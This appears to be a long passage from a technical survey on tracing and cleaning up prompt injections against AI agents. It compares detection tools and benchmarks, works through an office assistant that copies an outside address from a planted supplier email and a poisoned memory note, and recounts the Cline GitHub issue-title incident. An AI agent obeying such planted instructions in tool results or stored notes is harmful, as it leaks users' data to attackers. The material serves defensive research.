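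A source can also steer a decision without leaving any content in the action. Here a poisoned search result states that all results must go to a certain web address before the agent runs any code, and the agent calls an upload tool instead of the code tool it would normally have used. Cai and colleagues define steering by a counterfactual: if neutral text had replaced the source, the agent would have made a different call or none, although nothing in the call's arguments resembles the source. (In this example the attacker's web address does appear in the arguments, so it isn't a pure case.)

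The third route is through storage. Suppose an agent saves a confidential sales forecast on Monday, then retrieves it in a new session on Thursday and puts the figures in a report. In a log of Thursday's session, the report would appear to come from the agent's own notes. This route combines with the other two, because the retrieved note still has to affect the action, either by supplying content or by steering it.

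### NeuroTaint's graph and content checks

NeuroTaint, a program by Cai and colleagues, looks for all three routes after a run has finished. The operator lists which tools count as sources, such as web search, and which count as sinks, such as sending email. The program then builds a graph whose nodes are tool calls. Each edge has a taint label naming the original source, a confidence score, and a record of which check found the link.

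When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the labels beside the text. It also saves the whole graph at the end of the session and reloads it at the start of the next. If the agent retrieves the note days later, its old labels come back with it. NeuroTaint then waits until the agent calls a sink before running up to four checks for content from each labelled source. Retrieving a labelled note doesn't count as a finding by itself.

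The check that takes the least work is to look for a marker. NeuroTaint appends a random code to a source tool's output, and if the code appears in an argument to a later tool call, the agent must have copied it from that output. The software has to be in place during the run, and the check doesn't work on sources the software can't modify.

The next one measures overlap in wording between a source $x$ and an argument $y$:

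$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(x, y)|}{\min(|x|, |y|)},$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, and NeuroTaint reports a match at 0.15 or more. Taken literally, this formula would match almost anything. A subsequence can skip characters, and the letters of a short address occur in the right order somewhere in most long web pages. The examples in *Ghost in the Agent* refer to contiguous overlap, so the program presumably requires unbroken stretches of text.

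NeuroTaint detects rewording with a small model that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. It reports a match when the cosine of the angle between the source and argument vectors reaches 0.60. The threshold is 0.85 for retrieved documents and notes, which makes a reworded note harder to catch than a reworded web page. This comparison can also miss a short line planted in a long page, because the vector reflects the whole page. The last check therefore splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the argument.

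In the office example, E and N both contain the outside address. The wording check should match both to the copy line, which is the correct where-provenance even though either one alone would have been enough.

### Asking a model what would have happened

If all four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint looks for steering. It makes a second version of the context, replacing one source with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found". A language model, the judge, compares the two versions and decides whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the judge decides it would not, NeuroTaint reports the source.

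The worked example in *Ghost in the Agent* describes this step as querying the agent again, but the prompt asks for a prediction. A prediction is weaker evidence than a rerun. If an agent obeys a planted line in 60% of runs, the question has no single answer, and the judge's confidence score is its own uncalibrated estimate. The judge also sees the planted instruction in the original context and may blame it because it looks suspicious, even if the agent ignored it. A judge's answers can also depend heavily on its prompt. On the related question of whether an action matches the user's request, Sequeira and Iqbal's judge blocked 95% of attacks with a carefully tuned prompt and 76% with a basic one, using the same model. A prediction is easier to get than a rerun, though, since it uses about 457 tokens and needs no working copy of the agent and its tools.

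The order of the checks creates another problem, because NeuroTaint runs the causal check only if the content checks find nothing in the call. Suppose both planted lines are instructions to copy in the third person on the contact list, so the address comes from a trusted source. Nothing in the copy line resembles E or N, but the body of the email summarises E, as the user wanted, and that counts as content from an untrusted source. By this procedure, NeuroTaint would report the harmless link between E and the summary and would not check what caused the copy line.

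Now suppose the user had dictated the message, so the body contains nothing from E either. This time the causal check runs, replacing one source at a time.

| Sources the judge sees replaced | Would the assistant still copy the address? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E | Yes, because of N | NeuroTaint clears E |
| N | Yes, because of E | NeuroTaint clears N |
| E and N | No | NeuroTaint never asks |

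Even a judge that is always right would conclude that neither planted line caused the answer, because it is again applying the but-for test, which fails under overdetermination. Cai and colleagues do account for sources that affect the answer only in combination. Replacing either of those sources changes the answer, so NeuroTaint reports both.

The auditor could fix the example by first replacing all untrusted sources at once, as AttriGuard does with tool results, and then restoring them one at a time. The copy line disappears when all are replaced and returns when either E or N is restored alone, so three questions identify both. With fifty untrusted sources, this would take 51 questions. It would still miss an instruction that an attacker had split between two sources, because neither half alone would restore the copy line.

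### What TaintBench measures

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, content from a source is supposed to reach or steer a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may both occur but are not connected. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found). NeuroTaint scored 0.928, with a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, while FIDES scored 0.522.

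Part of this gap reflects the two systems' different purposes. FIDES enforces rules on labelled paths, and the test counted any path from a source to a sink as a report. FIDES therefore raised false alarms in 94 of 140 ordinary cases where nothing had passed along the path. It also reported nothing on four of the twenty frameworks, which may indicate a problem with the set-up. Leaving those four out would raise its F1 score only to about 0.58. On two older benchmarks that test for unsafe actions rather than for provenance, the two systems scored almost the same.

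NeuroTaint found all 75 cases that left a marker, shared wording or a matching fragment. It also found 75 of the 85 that required comparing meaning and 37 of the 40 that involved steering. NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or passed between agents, while FIDES found 5.

The false alarms are more worrying for an investigator. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the output covers the same topic as an untrusted source but didn't come from it, and NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in every one. It did so in only two of the other 186 unconnected scenarios. If half the unconnected scenarios had shared a topic with a source, precision would have been about 65%. Sources often share a topic in real incidents. For example, an assistant that summarises supplier emails will have read many texts about the same products and prices.

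The labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what the agent did. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models stopping some attacks before they reach a sink. If so, part of the drop came from runs that the benchmark counted as misses even though NeuroTaint correctly found no influence.

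### Working backwards from a suspicious call

TaintBench scores whether a program detects a connection, but an investigator also has to find where the attack entered. Yao and colleagues tested this with AgentTracer, which works backwards from a suspicious call.

AgentTracer takes its links from the agent's written reasoning. For each decision, a language model extracts the items the agent said it relied on, the operation it intended and the result it expected. The program matches the decision to a successful call and draws an edge from each of those items to the result. This method can link calls that share no data. In the attack with the access key, the reasoning can connect the download page to the call that clears the memory, even though that call has no arguments.

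The program also works out what the user's request permits, including supporting steps such as finding a file before sending it. It marks an edge if the operation, its target or a condition on it goes beyond what is permitted. From the suspicious call, it follows the marked edges back to their start. If the path starts at external content, AgentTracer reports an injection and the line of the log where the content entered. If it starts elsewhere, the program reports no injection, and the agent may have made a mistake instead.

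Yao and colleagues hid successful attacks among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. They compared methods on 100 of the attacks, using the same language model for every method that needed one. AgentArmor, a rival method, checks a graph of control and data dependencies against fixed rules, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, just read the logs.

| Method | Attacks detected | Entry point found | Attack steps recovered | Reported steps that belonged to the attack |
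|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88% | 93% |

NeuroTaint detected almost every attack but found the entry point in fewer than half, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a program can name the right source. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival programs from published descriptions, and the originals might have done better. The same people designed the test and the winning program, as with TaintBench.

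When Yao and colleagues replaced the links from the reasoning with links from each call to the next one in time, the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74% on another 100 attacks. Replacing the structured account of the user's permissions with a model's direct judgement reduced it to 64%.

But these links are also the method's main weakness, because they are the agent's own reports. Matching a stated reason to a successful call confirms that the call happened, but not that the reason was the real one. Earlier experiments on hints and suggestions found that models often leave out what influenced them. If the assistant writes in its reasoning only that the supplier wants a copy, AgentTracer will trace the copy line to E and miss N. Each test case also had just one annotated entry point, so the results don't show how well AgentTracer works when there are two. AgentTracer also has much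 less evidence to use when an agent keeps no record of its reasoning.

AgentTracer normally examines only the part of the log between the user's request and the suspicious call. Yao and colleagues outline an extension for stored instructions. When the path ends at a note, the extension searches older logs for the call that saved it and continues from there. They tried this on 45 attacks that crossed sessions and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

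### Memory lineage and the missing links

That search works only if the old logs survive and the note still matches what the agent saved. In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend storing each note with its lineage: its source, when it was written, which agent wrote it, the evidence supporting it, how the software transformed that evidence, and any later changes. They also recommend that memory systems distinguish raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. If the assistant reads a web page and saves "The user wants summaries copied to this address", the note looks like a record of the user's wishes. Its lineage would show that a stranger's page was its only basis. An investigator could then find every other note from the same page, and any later note the software had merged with one of them.

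All the memory systems in the survey support writing and retrieving notes to some degree, but none fully supports handling conflicting notes or checking a note against the evidence behind it. Only outside programs that track information flow, which in the survey include FIDES and NeuroTaint, fully support both. According to the survey, such tracking doesn't last beyond a single session. NeuroTaint seems to be an exception, since it saves its labels and graph, but the survey finds that even it only partially supports recognising outdated notes.

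Other links are missing because each line of research covers a different part of the chain. Citation checkers connect claims to retrieved documents but mostly ignore tools and memory. Programs that enforce security rules follow tool arguments, but they often don't check whether the evidence supports the action. None of the survey's 25 benchmark entries tests the complete chain from evidence through tools and memory to an action and its repair, and neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a note can be traced to its source. Few systems are reported to protect their logs against later alteration. The survey started with fifteen chosen works and used their citations to reach a total of 71, so it may have missed some systems.

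It also finds no agreed way to score a provenance graph. Researchers could replay the run once for each candidate and measure how many real dependencies a program recovers, but the same run can have several defensible graphs. One proposal is to score programs against a minimal graph, in which every edge is necessary to explain the output under replay. Wang and colleagues point out that this discards overdetermination. For the copy line, a minimal graph would contain U and just one of the planted lines. If that line were E, a program that found U and E would get full marks despite missing N, which would still be in the assistant's memory.

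## When a source may rightly decide an action

Suppose the organiser of Thursday's meeting sends an email moving it to Friday, and the office assistant updates the calendar. The email caused the change, and nothing went wrong. If the same email had made the assistant send company files to a new address, most people would call it an attack. Counterfactual replay gives the same result in both cases, because the action occurs with the email and not without it. The cases differ because the organiser has the authority to decide when the meeting takes place, but not who receives company files.

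Causing an action is therefore not the same as being at fault for it. In the copy-line example, the user's request U has the highest responsibility score, although the user did nothing wrong.

### The same payment with a different source

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured how far a causal score can differ from authority. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and either types her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The user authorised the same payment in both cases, but in the second the payment depends on text from a tool.

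They built 24 such pairs and scored each action by how much support it drew from the user's request and how much from untrusted text. Actions with lower scores look more like attacks. Moving the needed value from the user to a legitimate tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs, by an average of 1.18 with one scoring model and 1.01 with another. Then making the action unauthorised, for example by paying Mallory instead of Alice, lowered the average score by only about another 0.5. The harmless change had about twice the effect of the harmful one on average, although with the second model its effect was larger in only 14 of the 24 cases.

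The score correctly measured influence, since the account number did come from the tool, but it is a poor test of permission. A threshold that never flagged an authorised action missed 75% of the unauthorised ones with the first model and 62.5% with the second. On the same 24 cases, AttriGuard, the defence that weakens tool results and checks whether the agent still makes the call, blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

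### A permission for each choice

A source can have authority over one part of an action and none over another, so an investigator has to define permission separately for the tool and for each argument. For the assistant's email, a reasonable set of permissions would be:

| Choice | Sources that may determine it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send an email | U | The user asked for one |
| Recipient | U and the directory entry D | U names the manager, and D supplies the manager's address |
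| Copy line | U | Nobody gave any other source a say in who else receives the summary |
| Body | U, the supplier email E and the stored note N | U asks for a summary, and E and N may supply facts for it |

The provenance polynomials from database theory can express these permissions. The trust reading gave each source a single value, 1 or 0, for all purposes, but here the value depends on the choice being made. For the copy line, E and N get 0, so U·(E + N) is 0, as before. If the body depends on U·E, both sources get 1 and the result is 1, so the email is a permitted source for the body even though it is unauthorised for the copy line.

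This test still works when an action is overdetermined. An investigator who can't tell whether the assistant acted on E or N can still conclude that the copy line lacked authority, because neither source was allowed to determine it. Finding both sources is still important for the cleanup.

The recipient is harder, because D supplies an address that the user never mentioned. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes filling in the details of a task from widening it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's identifier, but an instruction in the same result to send a copy elsewhere would add a recipient the user did not authorise. An address that first came from a planted instruction gains no authority by reappearing in later tool results. By this principle, N has no more authority than the web page it came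 from, however often the assistant retrieves it. However, the defence built on these rules clears its records after each task, so applying them to N would require storing the note's lineage.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns permissions into rules that software can enforce. Its program, PACT, gives every argument in a tool call a role, such as destination, command, password or content, and gives each role a minimum level of trust. A value made from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one. Text from a web page may then fill the body of an email but not the recipient field. A single rule for the whole call would either block a legitimate summary of the page or let the page change who receives it.

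On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models, but the agents completed only 38% to 46% of their tasks. Inaccurate labels are part of the problem, since automatic labelling on 20 real tools got 87% of the roles and 77% of the value origins right. PACT also does not cover harmful text inside a permitted content field, or attacks that make an agent call a harmful tool using only trusted values. For example, an instruction to clear the agent's memory could get past a check on arguments, so the choice of tool needs its own permission.

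### Evidence that a value came from somewhere

A weaker requirement is that every choice be traceable to something the agent was given. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, use it to catch honest mistakes, such as sending $300 when the user said $30. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, makes up to three checks before an agent changes anything:

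1. The tool must suit the step that the agent is trying to carry out.
2. Each argument that should come from the context must follow from the user's request or an earlier tool result. The program exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. The context must leave only one reasonable action. A language model looks for alternatives without seeing the proposed action, so that it doesn't simply defend the agent's choice.

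She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether the action matched the user's intent, and averaged the results over eleven models. On 148 faulty runs, mostly with incomplete requests, the single prompt missed 44.3% of faults and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, the single prompt missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer successful WorkBench runs, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. On 34 runs that people had labelled as correct, it interrupted 14.5%, compared with 10.9% for the single prompt. This difference was not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

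An action can have traceable evidence without being permitted, though. The outside address appears in E, which the mail tool returned, so the copy line has the evidence the second check requires. A checking model might still flag the copy as unsuited to the task, but it judges the task from the agent's own plan, which a planted line could also have changed. If only N contained the address, the copy line would probably fail the check, because the program looks at the request and tool results but not at memory. The program would then block the leak for lack of evidence, without checking whether N had any authority.

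### Comparing what happened with what was allowed

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) adds the missing comparison between what an agent did and what the user's request permits. Its defence, AuthGraph, builds two graphs. The first records the agent's actions and the apparent source of each value. A separate language model produces the second from only the user's request and the list of tools, specifying the expected calls and the permitted source of each important argument. Because this model receives no tool results, text planted in them cannot influence its initial plan.

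In AuthGraph's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A planted hotel listing recommends the flight code EVIL-123, and the agent tries to book it. The agent uses the right tool, and the code comes from a tool result, but the plan allows flight codes only from the flight search. AuthGraph looks for EVIL-123 in the flight search results, doesn't find it and blocks the booking. It searches the original tool output instead of relying on the first graph because the planted text may have misled the model that built that graph.

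On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 79% to 76%. Without the check on argument sources, 18% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%.

For the office assistant, the plan should accept the recipient's address only from the directory and the copy line only from the user. The second rule is easy to forget because the user never mentioned copies. AuthGraph does not check an argument that has no rule, so the planner's instructions require a rule for every security-critical field. As with CaMeL, the protection fails if the memory software shows N to the planner.

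### When only the label changes

A model might give more weight to trusted sources without any outside check. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 tasks, each with eight pieces of evidence and a known correct next action. They examined the choice of tool and two arguments separately, which gave 1,350 choices. For each choice, they added a statement to the context and changed only whether its source was labeled trusted or untrusted, keeping the statement's wording and position the same. Some statements supported the correct choice and others competed with it, such as a statement saying to cancel an order when the user wants to exchange an item.

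Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases with competing statements and 1.7% of cases with supporting ones. The rate for competing statements ranged from 0.8% with Qwen3-4B to 15.0% with DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

A small difference is hard to interpret by itself. A model that ignored authority and followed every competing statement would make the same choice under both labels. So would a model that kept to the user's goal regardless of the statement. Separating correct choices from wrong ones helps distinguish the two:

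| With the trusted label | With the untrusted label | Share of competing cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 86.6% |
| Wrong | Correct | 4.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8.3% |

Most of the stability is therefore harmless. The 8.3% is ambiguous because the models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time even without the added statement. A competing statement raised that error rate to 12.2% when its source was labeled trusted and 9.5% when it was labeled untrusted, so the untrusted label removed about half of the added errors. However, the answer key stayed the same under both labels, so a model that followed a trusted competing statement was marked wrong even though the source was permitted.

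Unauthorised text can also have an effect that a correct answer hides. In one task, the user authorised two bags of luggage, while an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, the model answered four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it answered two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. Deleting only the preference from the full context would probably not have changed the answer, so a but-for test would have missed this effect.

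Telling the models which sources had authority reduced errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of the gain came from one Mistral model, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve. The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so these rates do not estimate how often real agents go wrong. The authority labels were words in the prompt, whereas a real agent's sources arrive through tools and memory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read source markers from the internal activity of four open-weight models with at least 97.5% accuracy. This shows that the marker is available inside the model, but does not show that the model uses it to judge authority.

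### A correct result on the wrong grounds

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) applies the same distinction to company workflows. An agent may reach the right decision while relying on a draft policy or an expired exception, and a test that scores only the decision would miss this. Salas requires every record cited as a basis for a decision to govern that decision, and none to be left out when all the governing records are needed.

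In five invented company scenarios, each run three times, a model that searched the records and acted on them directly chose the expected action in all 15 runs. In six of those runs, however, it cited records that did not govern the case. For example, it cited a public branding standard for a harmless change to the look of an internal tool. When the model could ask for a separate check of which records applied, all 15 actions were correct and it never cited a record that did not govern the case. When the check was compulsory, it cited such records in two runs. Since models can cite records they didn't use, the six runs prove only that the stated grounds were wrong.

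Salas also asks for evidence that work is finished and for a record of what depends on each rule. In another test, a privacy rule changed after an agent had completed six tasks. MATRIX, Salas's program for keeping such records, repeated only the one affected task in each of three runs, for a total of 3 repeats. A system without the records repeated all six tasks each time, for a total of 18. If a company withdrew an instruction to copy summaries to its archive, the same kind of record would let someone find the actions that had relied on it.

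### Vague requests, unwritten rules and tampered sources

Users often give instructions such as "do what the email says", which seem to hand all authority to the email. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases from AuthGraph's task, arguing that the user has chosen to trust the source and any harm follows from that choice. About 40% of AgentDyn's tasks delegate some trust to outside content in this way, so the exclusion matters. (They dropped only two missed attacks from the results on this ground, out of 60 samples.)

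One of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests that the exclusion is too broad. A user writes, "Invite Alice to my repo. Her info is in /user/info." An attacker has added a line to the file telling the agent to invite someone else. Wang and colleagues treat the resulting invitation as authorised because the address came from the file the user named. But the user chose Alice and relied on the file only for her address. AuthGraph can't detect the switch because it records which source an argument may come from, not whose address it should be. By contrast, a user who asks for whatever book a friend's document recommends does let the document determine the choice.

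Delegation can also have limits. If a user asks for replies to urgent emails, AuthGraph lets its planner read the inbox and extend the plan, but only with tools approved in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) instructs its checking model to consider whether the user explicitly asked the agent to obtain a value from a tool. When a request such as "handle it" could mean paying a bill or refusing it, ProvenanceGuard stops the action so that the user can clarify, which is less convenient but better than guessing about a payment.

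People rarely write down who may decide what. Even with a written guide, three outside annotators agreed unanimously on only 67% of 2,400 labels in Liao and colleagues' tasks. Written rules can also fail. Salas wrote one to detect when a case file lacked a required source of authority and tested it on 30 new files. It caught all 23 incomplete files but also blocked all seven complete ones.

These results count against a single rulebook for every situation, but many incidents can be judged without one. Hardly anyone would say that a supplier may add recipients to a company's internal email without asking. For less obvious cases, software can derive permissions from the request before the agent acts. These permissions are imperfect but useful, because after a leak everyone involved has a reason to say they never allowed the action.

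A permitted source can be compromised. If an attacker changes the manager's address in the staff directory, the assistant will send the summary to the attacker, and AuthGraph will trace the address to a permitted source. The investigator then has to find out who changed the directory entry and whether that person was allowed to. If the directory is a database that records its own changes, this may be much easier to establish than anything that happened inside the model. Similarly, E is permitted to supply prices for the summary, but those prices may be false.

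## What an investigator has to establish after an injection

Suppose the manager receives the office assistant's summary and asks who owns the outside address in the CC line. Nobody knows yet that a stranger planted anything. Starting from that email, an investigator has to answer seven questions to finish the cleanup, roughly in this order.

| Question | What can answer it | How strong the answer is |
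|---|---|---|
| Which action was harmful? | Permissions for each argument of each tool call | Strong if someone set the permissions beforehand, otherwise a judgement |
| Where did the planted text enter? | A search for copied values, which approximates where-provenance, and minimal sufficient sets | A match proves the text was present; a sufficient set proves it was enough |
| Which later steps did it affect? | Replay from the entry point with a benign version of the text | Good for large, repeatable differences, weak for small or random ones |
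| Did the assistant resist other planted texts? | Removing all suspect texts, then restoring each one alone | Good, except for instructions split between sources |
| What was stored or passed on? | Lineage of stored notes, or taint labels | Lineage is exact if the software recorded it; labels include too much |
| Which other runs read the same source? | A search of all logs for the source and anything derived from it | Good for what each run read, but no evidence of an effect |
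| What must be undone? | Deletion propagation | Exact in a database, approximate for an agent |

Context attribution mainly helps an investigator find the entry point when the context is too long to test every source. Influence functions become relevant if the investigator finds no source in the context.

### Working the office case

The investigator starts with the call to `send_email` and compares each field with the permissions. Only the copy field violates them, because only the user was permitted to determine it and the user never mentioned copies.

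Next, the investigator searches the context for the address and finds it in the supplier email E, in a request for copies of the company's summaries. A test seems to confirm the suspicion, because the assistant copies the address when given only the user's request U and E. The investigator deletes the email, blocks the supplier and closes the case. A week later, the memory software retrieves the stored note N for the next summary, and the assistant leaks again.

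The test was sound, but the investigator never checked whether any other source was also enough to produce the address. They would have found N by continuing the search past the first match, or by rerunning the original context without E's planted line, because the address would still have appeared.

Under the stipulated rule, one such rerun is conclusive. If a real assistant obeyed N in 60% of runs, it would fail to obey N in six reruns in a row only 0.4% of the time. If it obeyed N in only 10% of runs, that would happen 53% of the time, and it would take 44 reruns to bring the chance below 1%. The investigator therefore has to choose the lowest success rate for a planted line that the reruns should be able to detect.

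An investigator can identify E and N as causes by removing all the planted lines and restoring each one alone. This also shows which lines the assistant resisted. Suppose another supplier's email contains a hidden line asking the assistant to send the summary to a different address, and the assistant did not send it there. E brings back a leak when restored alone, but the hidden line does not. The investigator should still delete the hidden line, since the assistant might obey it next time.

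The attack through note N began when the assistant read a web page, P, a week earlier. To find P, the investigator needs the note's lineage or the log of the session that saved the note.

Comparing the actual run with the clean reruns may also reveal effects beyond the email. Suppose the assistant finished by saving a new note, K, which records that weekly summaries go to the manager with a copy to the outside address. The clean reruns produce no such note. K could cause the next leak even if the investigator had deleted both E and N.

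The search for other runs should therefore cover P, E, N and K. Colleagues' assistants may have read the same page or received the same email. The investigator then needs to check what the assistant did in each matching run.

Choosing which logs to search is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates this, although it covers cases where models broke into real systems during tests, not injections. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it believed could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of runs that also had access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter for signs such as public web addresses. The filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found no further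 cases of similar or greater severity.

### How deletion spreads through a database

Deletion propagation means working out which results must change when somebody deletes an input. With provenance polynomials, the database can do this without rerunning the query, by setting the deleted row's variable to 0 and removing every result whose polynomial becomes 0. In the travel portal, deleting the boat tour t5 leaves BayTours with the polynomial t1·t6, so it stays in the list, while deleting t7 removes HarborCruz.

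The same calculation shows what a complete cleanup would require in the office. If we treat the assistant's decisions as queries, the stored notes and next week's copy line L have the expressions

$$N = P, \qquad K = U \cdot (E + N), \qquad L = U' \cdot (K + N),$$

where U′ is next week's request. Setting E to 0 leaves K = U·P, and L is not 0 either. Setting both E and P to 0 makes N, K and L all 0.

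But N and K are stored text, so they remain after someone deletes the email and blocks the page. Databases have the same problem when they save a query's results to avoid recalculating them. The saved results stay unchanged until the software updates them, and deletion propagation is meant to make that update.

Circular support makes this harder. Suppose the memory software rewrites N whenever the assistant uses K, and rewrites K whenever it uses N. Each note is then a source for the other. A program that deletes a note only when it has no sources left would keep both, even after P is gone. Some databases avoid this mistake with a method called delete and rederive. They delete everything that might depend on the removed input, then restore whatever they can derive from what is left. Neither note would be restored, because nothing outside the circle supports it.

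This method suits agents because its first step doesn't require exact provenance. Taint labels mark too much, but that does no lasting harm here because the investigator can restore what was wrongly marked. The investigator sets aside every note and draft that carries the label of P or E, then reruns the steps that wrote them with the planted lines removed. Suppose the assistant had also saved a note that the user wants the summary by Friday. That note carries the labels too, because the assistant wrote it after reading the planted lines. The clean rerun produces the note again, so the investigator restores it, but it doesn't produce K, so K stays deleted.

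For an agent, the result is only approximate because reruns vary. A legitimate note may come back in different words or not at all, and someone has to decide whether two versions mean the same thing. Removing a planted text can also add results, just as deleting a row can add results to a database query that uses set difference. If the text told the assistant to ignore one supplier's invoices, the cleanup would have to include the invoices it skipped.

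The company also can't delete an email that has already reached a stranger. It can ask the recipient to destroy the summary, warn the suppliers whose prices were in it, and change any password it contained. The calculation can list the emails that need these steps.

### Labelling every step automatically

An investigator could answer some of the early questions with a program that labels each step of a log. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides data for training one, with 12,536 synthetic runs and 71,024 labelled steps. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each step is labelled benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. In a failed injection, the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it.

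Successful attacks occur in 5,536 of the runs. In some of these, the agent serves the attacker from the injection onwards. In others, it recovers after a step or two, or continues the user's task and takes one hijacked action later. Another 1,500 runs contain failed injections, and 1,500 contain harmless text that resembles an injection, such as a real request to send a report to the company's own audit address. The remaining 4,000 are ordinary runs.

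The look-alikes revealed a weakness in using a language model to review logs. The model that had generated the data rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes when checking them, often because they contained suspicious content. A manual audit of 1,200 runs from all categories found that 99.6% of the labels were correct, and it supported the look-alikes' labels over the model's objections.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) then trained a small network to label the steps and judge whether the run as a whole was compromised, using only the log and the user's contact list. They tested it on 1,722 runs with tasks not seen in training, and compared it with a simple classifier that uses clues such as suspicious words and outside recipients.

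| | DriftNet | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks flagged | 98.5% | 57.9% |
| Attacks flagged where the agent soon recovered | 98.6% | 11.1% |
| Attacks flagged where the agent acted later | 93.2% | 17.1% |
| Failed injections wrongly flagged | 0 of 218 | 37 of 218 |
| Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged | 6 of 204 | 17 of 204 |

DriftNet identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs. The steps it marked as hijacked had an average overlap of 0.979 with the steps that were actually hijacked, where 1 is a perfect match.

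These figures probably overstate how well it would work on a real log. Llama-3.3-70B wrote each run in one go, including the agent's reasoning, the tool results and the labels, so no agent read a planted line and then acted on it. The line counts as the cause because the script required it, and nobody can check this by replay.

The script also put the injections in predictable places. In 91% of the runs where every later step was hijacked, the injection came at step 3. In nearly all other attacks, it came at step 2. A program that could tell these two groups apart and always guessed the usual step would find the injection point in about 95% of attacked runs. Most of the invented users and companies in the logs also appear in only one category of run, so looking up a test run's user and company in the training data predicts with 87% accuracy whether it was attacked. Always giving the more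 common answer is 55% accurate.

No run contains more than one planted text, so the tests never include a case like E and N. The collection also leaves out memory and has no run longer than 11 steps. DriftNet could help an investigator decide which logs to read first, but its labels cannot show that a case has only one cause.

### A stolen publishing token

Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, was attacked in February 2026. It used an AI bot to sort issues, the problem reports people filed on its GitHub page. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed on 9 February that the bot was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which an attacker could combine with other weaknesses to reach the company's software releases. The bot's workflow inserted issue titles, which strangers write, into the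 bot's instructions.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) identifies the harmful action precisely. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a compromised token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of software packages. The package was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release except for a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Anyone can confirm this change by comparing the two packages, without a theory of how a model makes decisions.

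How the attacker got the token is less certain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats the explanation that the attacker planted instructions in an issue title. Khan showed that the bot could be manipulated this way. But according to his statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he ran his test on a mirror of Cline's repository, so it could not show how the thief got the token.

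*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds circumstantial evidence in a timeline built from public records. By 31 January, an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i" in "github", had opened and closed several test issues. Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes after Khan's disclosure and deleted the vulnerable workflows the same day. If the timeline is right, the attacker could not have used those workflows on 17 February. The token was probably stolen earlier and still worked after the workflows were deleted, much as N stayed in memory after E was deleted.

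By 11:23 a.m. on 17 February, Cline had published a corrected version and marked the bad one as deprecated, which warns people not to install it. This stopped the spread but did not remove OpenClaw from machines that already had it. LWN reports about 4,000 downloads, which helps in working out who else was affected, but it is not a count of compromised computers because one machine can download a package several times.

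### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

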